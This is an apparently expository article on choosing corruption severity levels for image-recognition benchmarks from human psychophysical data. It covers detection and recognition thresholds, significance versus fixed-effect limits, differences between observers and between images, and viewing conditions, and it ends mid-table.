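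The observer saw four images side by side and had to pick the distorted one. HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results* describes the procedure in more detail for a companion set of measurements with five observers. There was no time limit, and QUEST chose the distortion strengths over 20 to 30 trials. In the photograph data, the threshold is the strength at which observers are right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Distortions at this strength are so faint that the online gallery magnifies them tenfold.

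A designer could reuse this task for ImageNet-C's corruptions but not the thresholds, because ImageNet-C damages the whole picture. The threshold also depends on the background, since people notice noise much more easily on a smooth surface than on a textured one, as *Learning to Observe* (2019) explains. Calculating thresholds is not yet a good substitute for measuring them, because version 2.1 of HDR-VDP has an error of 4.8 decibels on the photograph data, a factor of about 1.7 in contrast.

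The threshold also depends on how observers compare the two versions. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes a standardized flicker test, which alternates the original and the compressed image in the same place, often eight times a second. If viewers see no flicker, the compression counts as visually lossless. Flicker usually exposes smaller changes than a side-by-side comparison, so it would probably lead to a milder corruption level for the benchmark.

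A corruption level set at the detection threshold would be much milder than anything in ImageNet-C's noise series. The mildest noise in that series has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels out of 255, which is easy to see. Testing at the detection threshold is useful for checking whether changes people cannot see affect a model's output, but it cannot show how well the model performs under plainly visible corruption, such as a frosted windscreen.

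### Where recognition begins to suffer

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) looked for the point at which image corruption starts to affect people's answers. They wanted a safety requirement that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the decision of a machine vision system, such as one in a self-driving car.

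About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers applied eight transformations to pictures from ImageNet: colour shifts (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. For each transformation, they made 1,000 pairs of original and transformed images. Five different people judged each image, giving 80,000 responses in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. A second experiment used four of the transformations on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

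Hu and colleagues did not express their limits as corruption strengths. They used a measure of *visual change*, which is 1 minus the score of an image-quality metric called visual information fidelity. It is 0 when the change is invisible or improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the metric finds less and less of the original's information. They set the limits as follows:

1. Sort the image pairs by visual change and divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width.
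2. Smooth the results with a spline, a flexible curve, to reduce the effect of chance and outliers.
3. In each interval, use a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level to compare people's accuracy with their accuracy on the originals.
4. Set the limit at the first interval where accuracy is significantly lower.

The paper describes step 4 this way, but its printed inequality selects the first interval with a probability of at least 0.05, which is not how a significance test normally works. The inequality may be an error, or the calculation may have differed from the description.

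A second limit, set in the same way, applies to *prediction preservation*, which means that people give the same answer to the transformed image as to the original, whether that answer is right or wrong. The table shows both limits in units of visual change.

| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: same answer | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
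| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Most of the ImageNet limits are very high. People could still tell cars from other things when, according to the metric, a noisy picture kept only 9% of the original's information, or a blurred one 2%. Some of the differences between the two limits are hard to explain. With contrast corruption, people seem to change their answers long before their accuracy drops on ImageNet, but long after it drops on CIFAR-10. At least part of that discrepancy is probably due to chance.

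Hu and colleagues compared these limits with the range of visual change in ImageNet-C. For brightness, ImageNet-C goes beyond what people tolerate. For Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, even its harshest images lie within the range where people still recognise cars as well as usual. In CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, brightness and frost exceed the human limits, while contrast and JPEG compression don't reach them. The benchmark images also cluster at certain amounts of visual change and leave gaps between them. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) builds on this by testing models over the full continuous range.

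The comparison shows that hand-picked levels can fall above or below a human limit. ImageNet-C's noise may still be strong enough for its own task, because choosing among 1,000 labels takes far more detail than deciding whether a picture contains a car. *SwordBench* left out level 5 because the damage often hides the object, and that finding is compatible with the comparison. The limits are also hard to convert into severity levels. Brightening affects dark and bright pictures differently, so a limit of 0.87 corresponds to a different brightness setting for each photograph.

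Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, to see whether the limits would hold for other photographs. The smoothed curves agreed within their confidence intervals, which is good evidence that the curves are stable. It is weaker evidence for the limits, which also depend on how many responses went into each test.

### Why a significance limit moves with sample size

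Suppose people get 95% of clean images right. In a one-sided 5% test, a drop in accuracy becomes significant when it exceeds about

1.645 · √(0.95 · 0.05 / n)

where n is the number of trials with damaged images. This treats the 95% as exactly known. With 50 trials the smallest significant drop is about 5 percentage points, and with 500 it is 1.6 points. To show what this does to a severity level, the last row of the table applies the formula to an invented observer in a sixteen-way naming task, with a Weibull curve (α = 0.40, β = 2) and a ceiling of 95%.

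| Trials at each strength | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant drop, in percentage points | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Noise strength that causes this drop | 0.097 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

The observer is the same in every column, but the limit falls by almost half with each tenfold increase in trials. It would keep falling towards zero, because a Weibull curve declines from the start. If people's accuracy were flat up to some strength, the limit would settle at that strength, but a small study still couldn't locate it.

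A small study misses small losses, so it sets the human limit too high, and the benchmark then requires models to tolerate corruption that already impairs human performance. The same problem can arise within a single study. Hu and colleagues used intervals of equal width, which may contain very different numbers of images, so a loss of a given size is easier to miss in an interval with few images. Their five responses to each image also all depend on that image's difficulty, so the binomial test understates the uncertainty.

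They held the models to a stricter standard than people, who passed unless the data showed a drop. A model passed only if the data ruled out a drop with 95% confidence, and none of the 13 did. ResNet-50, for example, scored 99.53% on clean images and 99.08% on noisy ones, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61. People with a drop that small and uncertain would have passed. With that standard error, ResNet-50 would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which was impossible because it would have needed more than 100%.

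Toxicologists have the same problem with their traditional no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose with no significant harmful effect. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), warns that studies with low statistical power tend to give higher values for this level. EFSA's earlier guidance on the *use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* calculated upper bounds on the effect the data could have missed. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal develops a tumour, these bounds ranged from about 3% to 30% extra risk, depending on the substance.

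The alternative is to fix the size of the effect first. The *benchmark dose* is the dose that produces a stated change, such as 10% extra risk, according to a curve fitted to all the data. More data narrow the interval around the estimated dose without systematically shifting the estimate. Toxicologists usually take the lower end of the interval, so a poor study leads to a more cautious limit. According to a 2026 *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process*, the older method is still the usual basis for pesticide limits.

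A benchmark designer can do the same by defining the first loss as, for example, a drop of 3 percentage points below clean accuracy, and reading the corruption strength from the fitted psychometric function. This needs many trials because the curve is nearly flat close to clean accuracy. In the worked example of constant stimuli, even the 90% threshold was uncertain by 14%. But the designer would know what the level meant, and using the lower end of the threshold's uncertainty interval would reduce the risk that corruption makes the labels invalid.

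### What 75% correct means in different tasks

A fixed accuracy avoids the problem of significance, but its meaning depends on the number of possible answers. With 2% lapses, performance runs from 50% to 98% in a two-choice task and from 6.25% to 98% in a sixteen-way task. The position of 75% correct between the floor and the ceiling is therefore

- two choices: (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) = 52%
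- sixteen choices: (0.75 − 0.0625) / (0.98 − 0.0625) = 75%

If the underlying Weibull curve were the same in both tasks, with α = 0.40 and β = 2, the 75% threshold would be a noise strength of 0.32 with two choices and 0.21 with sixteen. *ASTEROID* (Vancleef, Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar calculation for a test of depth vision and estimates that people need about 1.4 times as much depth signal to reach 75% correct with four choices as with two.

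Researchers have three common ways to put such results on one scale. *Correction for guessing* removes the answers that were right by luck:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

Correcting for guessing turns 75% correct into 50% when there are two choices and 73% when there are sixteen. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) used this correction to compare studies of how neighbouring letters interfere with reading a letter. The studies had 2 to 25 possible answers and used criteria from 62.5% to 80% correct. Converting them all to one standard changed some results by a third.

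The formula assumes that an observer either recognises the object or guesses at random. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* calls this high-threshold theory. Kurzawski and colleagues say that it makes sense for yes/no tasks but not for identification, and that they use it for convenience. The assumption fails for objects when observers have partial knowledge. Someone who can make out a furry animal with four legs will guess among dog, cat and bear rather than all sixteen categories, and will be right about a third of the time. The correction would count those lucky guesses as recognition.

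The *midpoint* rule puts the threshold halfway between chance and the ceiling. *Spatiotemporal integration of visual stimuli* used this rule but ignored lapses, setting the threshold at 75% correct for a two-choice task and 62.5% for a four-choice task. Unlike the correction for guessing, the midpoint rule takes the ceiling into account, but it allows only one threshold per curve. It also hides differences in the ceiling. If people recognise only 88.5% of clean photographs, as in the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the midpoint with sixteen choices is 47% correct, compared with 52% for an observer with 2% lapses.

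The third measure, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. It assumes that each possible answer produces a noisy amount of evidence in the observer's mind and that the observer picks the answer with the most. The evidence for the right answer is higher on average, and d′ is the size of this advantage in standard deviations. With M possible answers, the probability of a correct choice is

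P = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(M − 1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. For each possible value x of the evidence for the right answer, the formula multiplies the density at x by the probability that all M − 1 wrong answers have less evidence. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) gives the d′ required for 75% correct as 0.95 with two choices, 1.68 with four and 2.50 with sixteen. *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gives an approximation that needs no integral and is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. For sixteen choices, it is Φ((d′ − 1.731) / 1.141).

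The next table shows which accuracies each method treats as equivalent. The second row starts from the midpoint, and the others start from 75% correct with two choices.

| Method | 2 choices | 4 choices | 16 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for guessing | 75% | 62.5% | 53% |
| Midpoint, with 2% lapses | 74% | 61.5% | 52% |
| Equal d′ (0.95) | 75% | 54% | 25% |

The methods give very different results for sixteen choices. Under the d′ method, an observer who is right 75% of the time with two choices would be right only 25% of the time with sixteen, because any of the fifteen wrong answers might by chance have more evidence. Neither assumption fits object naming well. The d′ formula treats all wrong answers as equally unlike the right one, although a noisy dog looks more like a cat than like a clock. Vancleef and colleagues rejected the d′ model for depth detection because it predicts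 that even the weakest signal improves performance a little, whereas measured curves start flat. They also cite evidence that people take only slightly longer when there are more alternatives, as if the target popped out.

The designer of a new benchmark can avoid converting thresholds between tasks by using one task throughout and giving models the same sixteen categories as people. For detection thresholds with two choices, d′ is better justified because there is only one wrong answer. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a study of depth perception, sets its threshold at a d′ of 1, which is 76% correct.

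### One criterion or several

A single criterion is easy to explain and takes fewer trials to measure well, and it can be chosen from a fairly wide range with little loss of precision. Vancleef and colleagues simulated 20-trial sessions in a four-choice task and found that thresholds were most precise near 66% correct and almost as precise anywhere from 50% to 80%. They chose 75% because getting a third of the trials wrong might discourage children. A benchmark with one level, at 75% or 50%, could likewise put all its human trials where they are most useful for estimating that threshold.

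However, a single level cannot show how performance changes with corruption strength. A model might match people at their 50% threshold but make more mistakes than they do on lightly corrupted images, which matter more in everyday use. A single level also stops distinguishing models once most of them do very well or very badly. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues kept accuracy above chance at their harshest corruption level, so they could still see which stage of a classifier had failed.

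Matching corruptions at one accuracy also doesn't match them at others. Suppose a designer finds the 50% thresholds for two corruptions in a sixteen-way task with 2% lapses. One has a gradual curve (β = 2) and the other a steep one (β = 4). Because the corruptions' parameters may have different units, the table gives each strength as a multiple of that corruption's 50% threshold.

| Corruption strength ÷ 50% threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
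|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, gradual corruption | 82% | 67% | 50% | 35% | 24% |
| Accuracy, steep corruption | 94% | 79% | 50% | 21% | 8% |

The curves cross at 50%. If the designer halved both strengths to get a milder level, people would do 12 points worse on the gradual corruption than on the steep one. At one and a half times the threshold, they would do 16 points better on the gradual one. A model with exactly human eyesight would therefore seem to handle the steep corruption better at the mild level and the gradual one better at the harsh level, but only because of where the levels were placed.

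Pharmacologists face the same difficulty when they compare drugs. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* explains that the ratio of two drugs' potencies is constant only if their dose-effect curves are parallel on a logarithmic dose axis, which is rare. Otherwise the ratio depends on the size of the effect. For image corruptions, the remedy is to measure a threshold at every accuracy the benchmark uses. Halfway through the range, the two corruptions above need the same relative strength, but for 90% correct, the gradual one has to drop to 0.35 times its 50% threshold and the steep one only to 0.59 times.

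One fitted curve gives the threshold for every criterion, so the harder question is how low the criterion can be before the labels lose their meaning. The table uses the thresholds from the worked example of constant stimuli. The last row applies the correction for guessing, so it is probably too high if people often guess from partial knowledge.

| Criterion, with sixteen choices | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
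|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise strength | 0.119 | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.505 |
| Share of images the observer really recognises | 89% | 73% | 47% | 20% |

At the 25% level, the observer cannot recognise four out of five images, and one in five of their correct answers is a lucky guess. A model's error at this level is therefore weak evidence that it falls short of human vision. The 50% level is useful for comparing models with people, because human accuracy is known there, but a model's errors are hard to interpret on their own. Whose accuracy the criterion refers to also matters, since one person may recognise an image that another cannot.

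A reasonable set of corruption levels would include a mild level, defined by a small fixed drop from clean accuracy, and levels at 75% and 50% correct. Defining the mild level by a drop is safer than fixing it at 90% correct, which observers may not reach even on clean photographs. If the designer adds a 25% level, its results should not count toward the main score.

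## Differences between observers and between images

A designer who sets a severity level at 75% correct has to specify which observers and photographs that accuracy refers to. Thresholds vary between observers, so "the human threshold" is a distribution of corruption strengths rather than a single value. They also vary between photographs, so noise that completely hides one dog may leave another easy to recognise.

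### What pooling does to the curve

The simplest way to combine observers is to add up their answers and fit one psychometric function. This pooled curve is the average of the individual curves, and it is flatter than a typical one. If each person's curve is a cumulative normal with spread s, and the midpoints of these curves vary between people with a standard deviation of τ, the pooled curve has

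pooled spread = √(s² + τ²)

With s = 1 and τ = 0.75, the pooled spread is 1.25. The midpoint stays in place, but thresholds far from it move further away. The table shows the effect in a sixteen-way naming task with 2% lapses. Corruption strengths are distances from the midpoint in units of one person's spread, so negative numbers mean milder corruption.

| Criterion | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
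| Typical observer's threshold | −1.36 | −0.67 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Threshold from the pooled curve | −1.70 | −0.84 | 0.07 | 1.03 |
| Typical observer's accuracy at the pooled threshold | 94% | 80% | 49% | 20% |

The pooled curve makes the mild corruption levels too weak and the harsh level too strong for the typical observer. Its thresholds are still right for predicting how often a randomly chosen person would be correct.

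How much pooling widens the curve depends on the ratio of τ to s. The invented noise observer's curve (β of about 2) has a spread of 0.64 on a natural-log axis. If thresholds vary by 20% from person to person, pooling widens that curve by 5%. For a corruption with a steeper curve (β = 4), the same variation would widen it by 18%.

### How much observers differ

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured a 50% threshold for each of 20 people in a sixteen-way naming task. Each person saw 800 greyscale photographs for 200 milliseconds each, at ten noise levels. The software mixed every photograph with noise:

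displayed image = w · photograph + (1 − w) · noise

A lower w means a harder picture. The average threshold was w = 0.255 for pixel noise, which was independent from pixel to pixel, and 0.315 for cloudy noise, in which neighbouring pixels resembled each other. Jang and colleagues also compared the 20 people with eight neural networks, and their reported test statistics imply that the standard deviation of the people's thresholds was at most about 0.05 for pixel noise and 0.03 for cloudy noise. This corresponds to variation of at most about 30% and 15% in the ratio of noise to picture. The real differences between people must be smaller, because these figures include measurement error.

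The gap between a person's two thresholds averaged 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.020, so cloudy noise was harder for nearly everyone. A person's tolerance for one type of noise seems to carry over to the other, which is encouraging for benchmarks meant to match corruption types to each other.

For low contrast and blur, readers can fit a separate curve to each observer's data from the Tübingen laboratory. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues released every observer's accuracy in every condition of their 2018 experiments. With about five observers per experiment, however, the data give only a rough estimate of how much thresholds vary between observers. Even with five perfectly measured thresholds, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between observers would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value. With 20 observers, it would run from 0.8 to 1.5 times.

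Chance also makes observers look more different than they are. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) shows error bars that span the range from the worst to the best of five observers. Each observer completed 160 trials at each corruption strength in the noise and contrast experiments. With that many trials, five people with identical eyesight scoring near 50% correct would typically differ by about 9 percentage points from worst to best, so a bar of that length is no evidence of real differences.

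Repeated measurements can separate real differences from chance. ModelFest, a public set of contrast-detection thresholds, contains four thresholds per observer for each of 43 patterns, from 16 observers. In *Power Contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) statistically separated real differences from chance in another detection task, which measured how much better people see a faint pattern with two eyes than with one. The measured advantage had a standard deviation of 3.6 decibels across 38 people, a factor of 1.5 in contrast. Baker and colleagues estimate that real differences between people accounted for only 1.3 decibels, a factor of 1.16.

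These figures probably understate the differences in the general population. The observers in the 2017 experiments were students aged 19 to 28, and Jang and colleagues' observers were aged 19 to 33. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that young children are worse than adults at recognising objects in noise. Geirhos and colleagues tested everyone's eyesight before their 2021 experiments, which gives clean data but doesn't represent people with poor vision.

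Viewing conditions add further differences when people take part at home. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in ten households rate compressed videos on large televisions. Two people in the same home tended to be similarly strict and similarly consistent, but people in different homes with the same television model did not. Room lighting could explain this, although Zhu and colleagues point out that people who live together are often couples with similar backgrounds and habits.

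### Choosing one strength for a group

Suppose the 75% thresholds of a large population centre on a noise strength of 0.215, as in the worked example of constant stimuli, and vary by 20% from person to person. The severity level then depends considerably on the rule for summarising the group.

| Rule for the 75% level | Noise strength | Typical observer's accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the observers' log thresholds | 0.215 | 75% |
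| Pooled curve | 0.209 | 76% |
| 75% of people can still reach 75% correct | 0.188 | 80% |
| 90% of people can still reach 75% correct | 0.166 | 83% |
| Best of 5 observers | 0.271 | 64% |
| Best of 20 observers | 0.312 | 56% |
| Best of 100 observers | 0.355 | 48% |

The *mean threshold* requires fitting a separate curve for each observer. It describes a typical person, and the scatter of the individual thresholds gives a valid standard error. But every observer has to complete enough trials for a usable fit, and a single failed fit can shift the mean substantially. Baker and colleagues discarded estimates of the two-eye advantage below 0.12 or above 32 because the fits had evidently failed.

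The *best observer* is a poor basis for setting a level because the result depends on how many people took part. In the table, going from 5 observers to 100 raises the noise strength by nearly a third. Measurement error makes this worse, since the highest estimate often comes from someone who guessed luckily. The best observer is still useful for checking labels, because if even one person reliably recognises an object, the picture contains enough information to justify its label.

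A *hierarchical model* fits all the observers' curves together, along with the distribution they come from. For a naming task it could look like this:

1. The number of correct answers from observer i at strength x follows a binomial distribution with probability ψᵢ(x).
2. ψᵢ is a Weibull curve with the observer's own αᵢ and βᵢ.
3. Across observers, ln αᵢ is normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation τ, and ln βᵢ has a mean and standard deviation of its own.
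4. Priors describe what the experimenter knows about these means and standard deviations before the experiment.

If an observer has many trials, their own data largely determine their αᵢ. If they have few, the model pulls their estimate towards the group mean, so an extreme fit distorts the results much less. The designer can use the posterior to estimate the typical person's threshold, the spread between people, or the strength that 75% of people can handle, each with an interval. *Lawful kinematics link eye movements to the limits of high-speed perception*, a study of how well people see fast-moving patterns, used the Palamedes Toolbox to fit all its observers and conditions in one such model.

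*Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar model to touch, using data from nine people who judged which of two moving surfaces was faster. It also shows how to reuse an older data set with a *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data. An old trial counts as much as a new one when a₀ is 1 and is ignored when a₀ is 0. A benchmark designer could reuse the Tübingen data this way, giving them less weight than new data because the pictures and noise were different.

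A hierarchical model can't make up for a small group of observers. Data from five observers provide little information about τ, so the prior largely determines both the estimate of τ and any estimate of what 75% of people can do.

### How many observers, and how many trials each

Baker and colleagues start from a formula for the spread of measured values across a group:

σ = √(σ_b² + σ_w²/k)

Here σ_b is the real spread between people, σ_w is the spread of a single trial within a person, and k is the number of trials per person. Dividing σ by the square root of the number of observers gives the standard error of the group mean. In the worked example, 560 trials located the 50% threshold to within about 5%, so σ_w is about 1.1 in natural-log units. The next table assumes that σ_b is 20% and divides 5,600 trials among different numbers of people.

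| Observers | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per observer | 1,120 | 560 | 280 | 140 | 56 |
| Standard error of the mean threshold | 9.1% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Giving the five observers ten times as many trials would reduce their standard error only from 9.1% to 9.0%, because more trials would measure those five people more precisely but wouldn't make them more representative.

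Someone who fitted one ordinary curve to all 5,600 answers would miss this. The software would report a standard error of about 1.5% in every column, because it would treat the answers as if they came from one person. Mezzetti and colleagues call such standard errors invalid for this reason. The pooled curve therefore needs as many observers as the mean threshold does, and its standard error needs to come from a bootstrap that resamples whole observers instead of single answers.

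Reaction-time research supports the same conclusion. In *How Many Participants?*, Miller (2023) simulated experiments by sampling from eight large data sets, keeping the total number of trials constant. For most of the 19 effects studied, testing many people with few trials each gave more statistical power than testing few people with many trials each.

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) defend the opposite approach, testing a few people for many trials in a darkened room with a calibrated monitor, a fixed viewing distance and timing accurate to the millisecond. They argue that online studies lose this control, which matters especially for low-contrast pictures. Their design suits their purpose of comparing people and models on the same images. But a benchmark level is meant to apply to people in general, and five students are too few to establish one, even with well-controlled viewing conditions.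 About 20 to 40 observers with 140 to 280 trials each, in a controlled room, would be a reasonable compromise for estimating a mean threshold.

If all participants use a screen that is too dim, or all are young and healthy, the estimate settles on the wrong value however many people are tested. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) compared results from the same naming task run online and in a laboratory. With pictures shown for 17 milliseconds, laboratory accuracy was about half the online accuracy, probably because slow home monitors kept the pictures visible for about twice as long as intended. With ten seconds of viewing, the laboratory group was nearly perfect and the online group about 10% worse, probably because of distractions. Testing more people online would not correct either error.

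### The share of people who still succeed

Image-compression researchers have worked with a quantile rule for years. They want to know how far they can compress a picture before viewers notice. Lin, Hosu and colleagues (2020), in *SUR-FeatNet*, set out the definitions. A viewer's *just noticeable difference*, or JND, is the lowest distortion level at which that viewer can tell the compressed picture from the original. The *satisfied user ratio* at level x is the share of people who notice nothing at that level:

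SUR(x) = P(JND > x)

The 75% point is the highest distortion level at which at least 75% of viewers are still satisfied, meaning they have not yet noticed damage. Lin and colleagues number JPEG's quality settings, which run from 100 down to 1, as distortion levels 1 to 100. If ten viewers first notice damage at levels 22, 30, 35, 38, 41, 45, 50, 52, 60 and 71, then eight are still satisfied at level 34 but only seven at level 35, so the 75% point is level 34.

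With so few people, the curve has coarse steps, so researchers usually fit a smooth distribution to it. *Prediction of Satisfied User Ratio for Compressed Video* (2017) uses a normal distribution, which puts the 75% point 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. The normal distribution suits some data sets better than others. Lin and colleagues report that nearly all the videos in one large collection passed a test of normality, but only 29 of 50 pictures in another did. Zhu, Le Callet and colleagues (2022), in *On the benefit of parameter-driven approaches for the modeling and the prediction*, reject the normal assumption as "neither practical nor accurate". Lin and colleagues instead compare many distributions and choose the one that fits best.

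A rating experiment gives some evidence that about three quarters of viewers see no difference at the 75% point. In the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, viewers scored the difference between each video and its original from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). At the 75% point, three quarters of viewers should give a 5 and the rest a 4, for an average of 4.75. The measured average was 4.79, with a 95% interval from 4.64 to 4.93. Ratings from 20 people were too coarse to be useful for single videos. The difference from the original was statistically significant for only about 11% of the videos.

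For recognition, the rule must specify both the percentage of correct answers that counts as success for one person and the percentage of people who must reach it. Requiring 75% of people to name 75% of the objects is stricter than requiring 75% correct on average, and it lowers the noise strength in the earlier example from 0.215 to 0.188. The stricter condition suits a safety requirement, because a level that most people can handle is a fair minimum to demand of a machine. The mean threshold is easier to interpret when comparing a model with ordinary human performance.

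This requires a larger group. If 75% of a sample succeeds, the standard error of that share is 19 percentage points with 5 people, 8 with 30 and 4 with 100. The compression data sets described by Lin and colleagues have 25 to 50 viewers per picture or video, so the standard error is still 6 to 9 points. Errors in the individual thresholds also exaggerate the spread between people, which moves the estimate away from the center of the distribution. With 56 trials per person, the level in the example would come out at 0.182 instead of 0.188. A hierarchical model corrects this because it estimates the measurement error and the spread between people separately.

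### One setting, different pictures

The same corruption strength can hide the object in one photograph and make it easier to see in another. Level 3 of ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, for example, adds 0.3 to pixel values. In a photograph of a white cat in snow, with values between 0.75 and 0.95, every pixel would reach the maximum of 1 and the cat would disappear. In a photograph of a black cat at night, with values between 0.05 and 0.25, the pixels would move to between 0.35 and 0.55 and keep all their differences, so the cat may even be easier to see. For such a dark picture, accuracy could rise before it falls as the corruption gets stronger, and a curve that only falls would not fit.

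Undamaged photographs also vary in difficulty. Mayo and colleagues measured the difficulty of 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes. A photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a masking pattern. The viewer then chose one of 50 object names. Online, 2,647 people gave 200,382 usable answers. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and nobody saw the same photograph twice.

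The *minimum viewing time* of a photograph is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers name the object. Most photographs needed only a brief flash, but some needed the full ten seconds. Easy photographs tended to show a typical example of the object, while hard ones had odd lighting, blur or something blocking the object. ObjectNet was about as easy for people as ImageNet, although its designers had tried to avoid the biases of web photographs. Mayo and colleagues calculate that easy images account for nearly 90% of a model's score on such data sets.

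With seven viewers per duration, the value for a single photograph is uncertain. If 70% of people can recognise an object at some duration, there is a one-in-eight chance that fewer than four of the seven will. The overall distribution is more reliable because it rests on 42 answers to each of thousands of photographs. Short viewing times and noise also impair recognition differently, so a photograph that people recognise in 17 milliseconds may be unrecognisable under heavy corruption.

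Jang and colleagues measured noise thresholds for individual photographs directly. In their second experiment, 20 new observers watched each of 800 photographs emerge from pixel noise. w rose from zero by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds until the observer pressed a key and named the object. Correct answers earned fewer points as the picture became clearer, and the researchers later converted the points into money. This encouraged observers to respond early but discouraged wild guesses. Observers were right 90.3% of the time, and the researchers used the correct answers to determine the threshold for each photograph.

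The observers agreed well about which photographs were hard. When Jang and colleagues split the observers' data into random halves, the two sets of thresholds correlated at 0.94. If the halves were groups of ten people, this implies a correlation of about 0.61 between any two individuals. One person's results are therefore only a rough guide to a photograph's difficulty, but the average of ten people is a good one. A neural network trained on noisy pictures predicted people's thresholds with a correlation of 0.53, so for now it cannot replace human observers.

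### One strength for all images, or one for each

If the whole collection is shown at one strength, the average recognition rate hides this variation. Suppose the spread of thresholds across photographs is twice the spread of the curve for a single photograph. At the strength where people recognise half of the collection, they would recognise about a quarter of the photographs more than 90% of the time and another quarter less than 10% of the time. They would recognise few of them close to 50% of the time. A model's errors on the hardest quarter would mean little, because most people couldn't recognise the object either.

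Setting a separate strength for each photograph would solve that problem and make the original labels about equally fair for all of them. But it would require measuring many thresholds, and the benchmark would no longer resemble any physical condition, because sensor noise in a real camera isn't adjusted to suit each subject. It would also erase useful information. For example, Geirhos and colleagues' image-by-image comparison of mistakes would lose much of its value if every image were equally hard for people.

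An ordinary staircase can't find the recognition threshold of a single photograph, because it needs dozens of answers to the same picture at different corruption levels, and an observer who has recognised the object once will remember it, even in heavy noise. The experiments described here mostly avoid repetition. Geirhos and colleagues (2017) never showed an observer the same image twice within an experiment. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, pooled 927,296 answers from 1,472 people, each of whom saw any given image only once or twice on average, to prevent memorisation.

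This leaves two practical methods:

- **Many people, one trial each.** Different observers see the photograph at different strengths, and the designer fits a curve to their combined answers. The software can even run a staircase across people, using each person's answer to choose the strength for the next person. The result is a pooled curve, with the flattening that comes from differences between observers.
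- **Slow emergence from noise.** Each observer gives one threshold per photograph in a single trial, as in the second experiment by Jang and colleagues. But the threshold depends on how cautious the observer is, and the picture keeps getting clearer while they decide. The method is better for ranking photographs than for finding the strength at which people are 75% correct.

Detection thresholds don't have this problem, because the observer sees the clean photograph for comparison anyway, so remembering what it shows doesn't help. *Picture-wise* JNDs are detection thresholds measured separately for each image. *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023) describes a set of 300 source images, for which viewers found the first visibly damaged version and then clicked on the regions where they noticed the damage. Adaptive methods work well for measuring these thresholds.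 Lin and colleagues describe a study that used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible distortion levels. *Analysis and prediction of JND-based video quality model* (2018) points out that viewers are surest of their answers in the early rounds of such a search, when the differences are largest.

For a recognition benchmark, the most sensible choice is probably to use one corruption strength for all images and roughly measure each image's difficulty. The designer could then remove photographs that hardly anyone recognises at a given level, or report scores for easy and hard photographs separately. Either would deal with the worst label problems, and others could still reproduce the corruption strength with one line of code.

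### The conditions behind a threshold

A threshold holds only for the conditions under which it was measured, and these vary widely between studies. The table gives picture width in degrees of visual angle. At the viewing distance of 107 centimetres used in Tübingen in 2021, 3 degrees is about 5.6 centimetres on the screen.

| Study | Viewing time | Picture width | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
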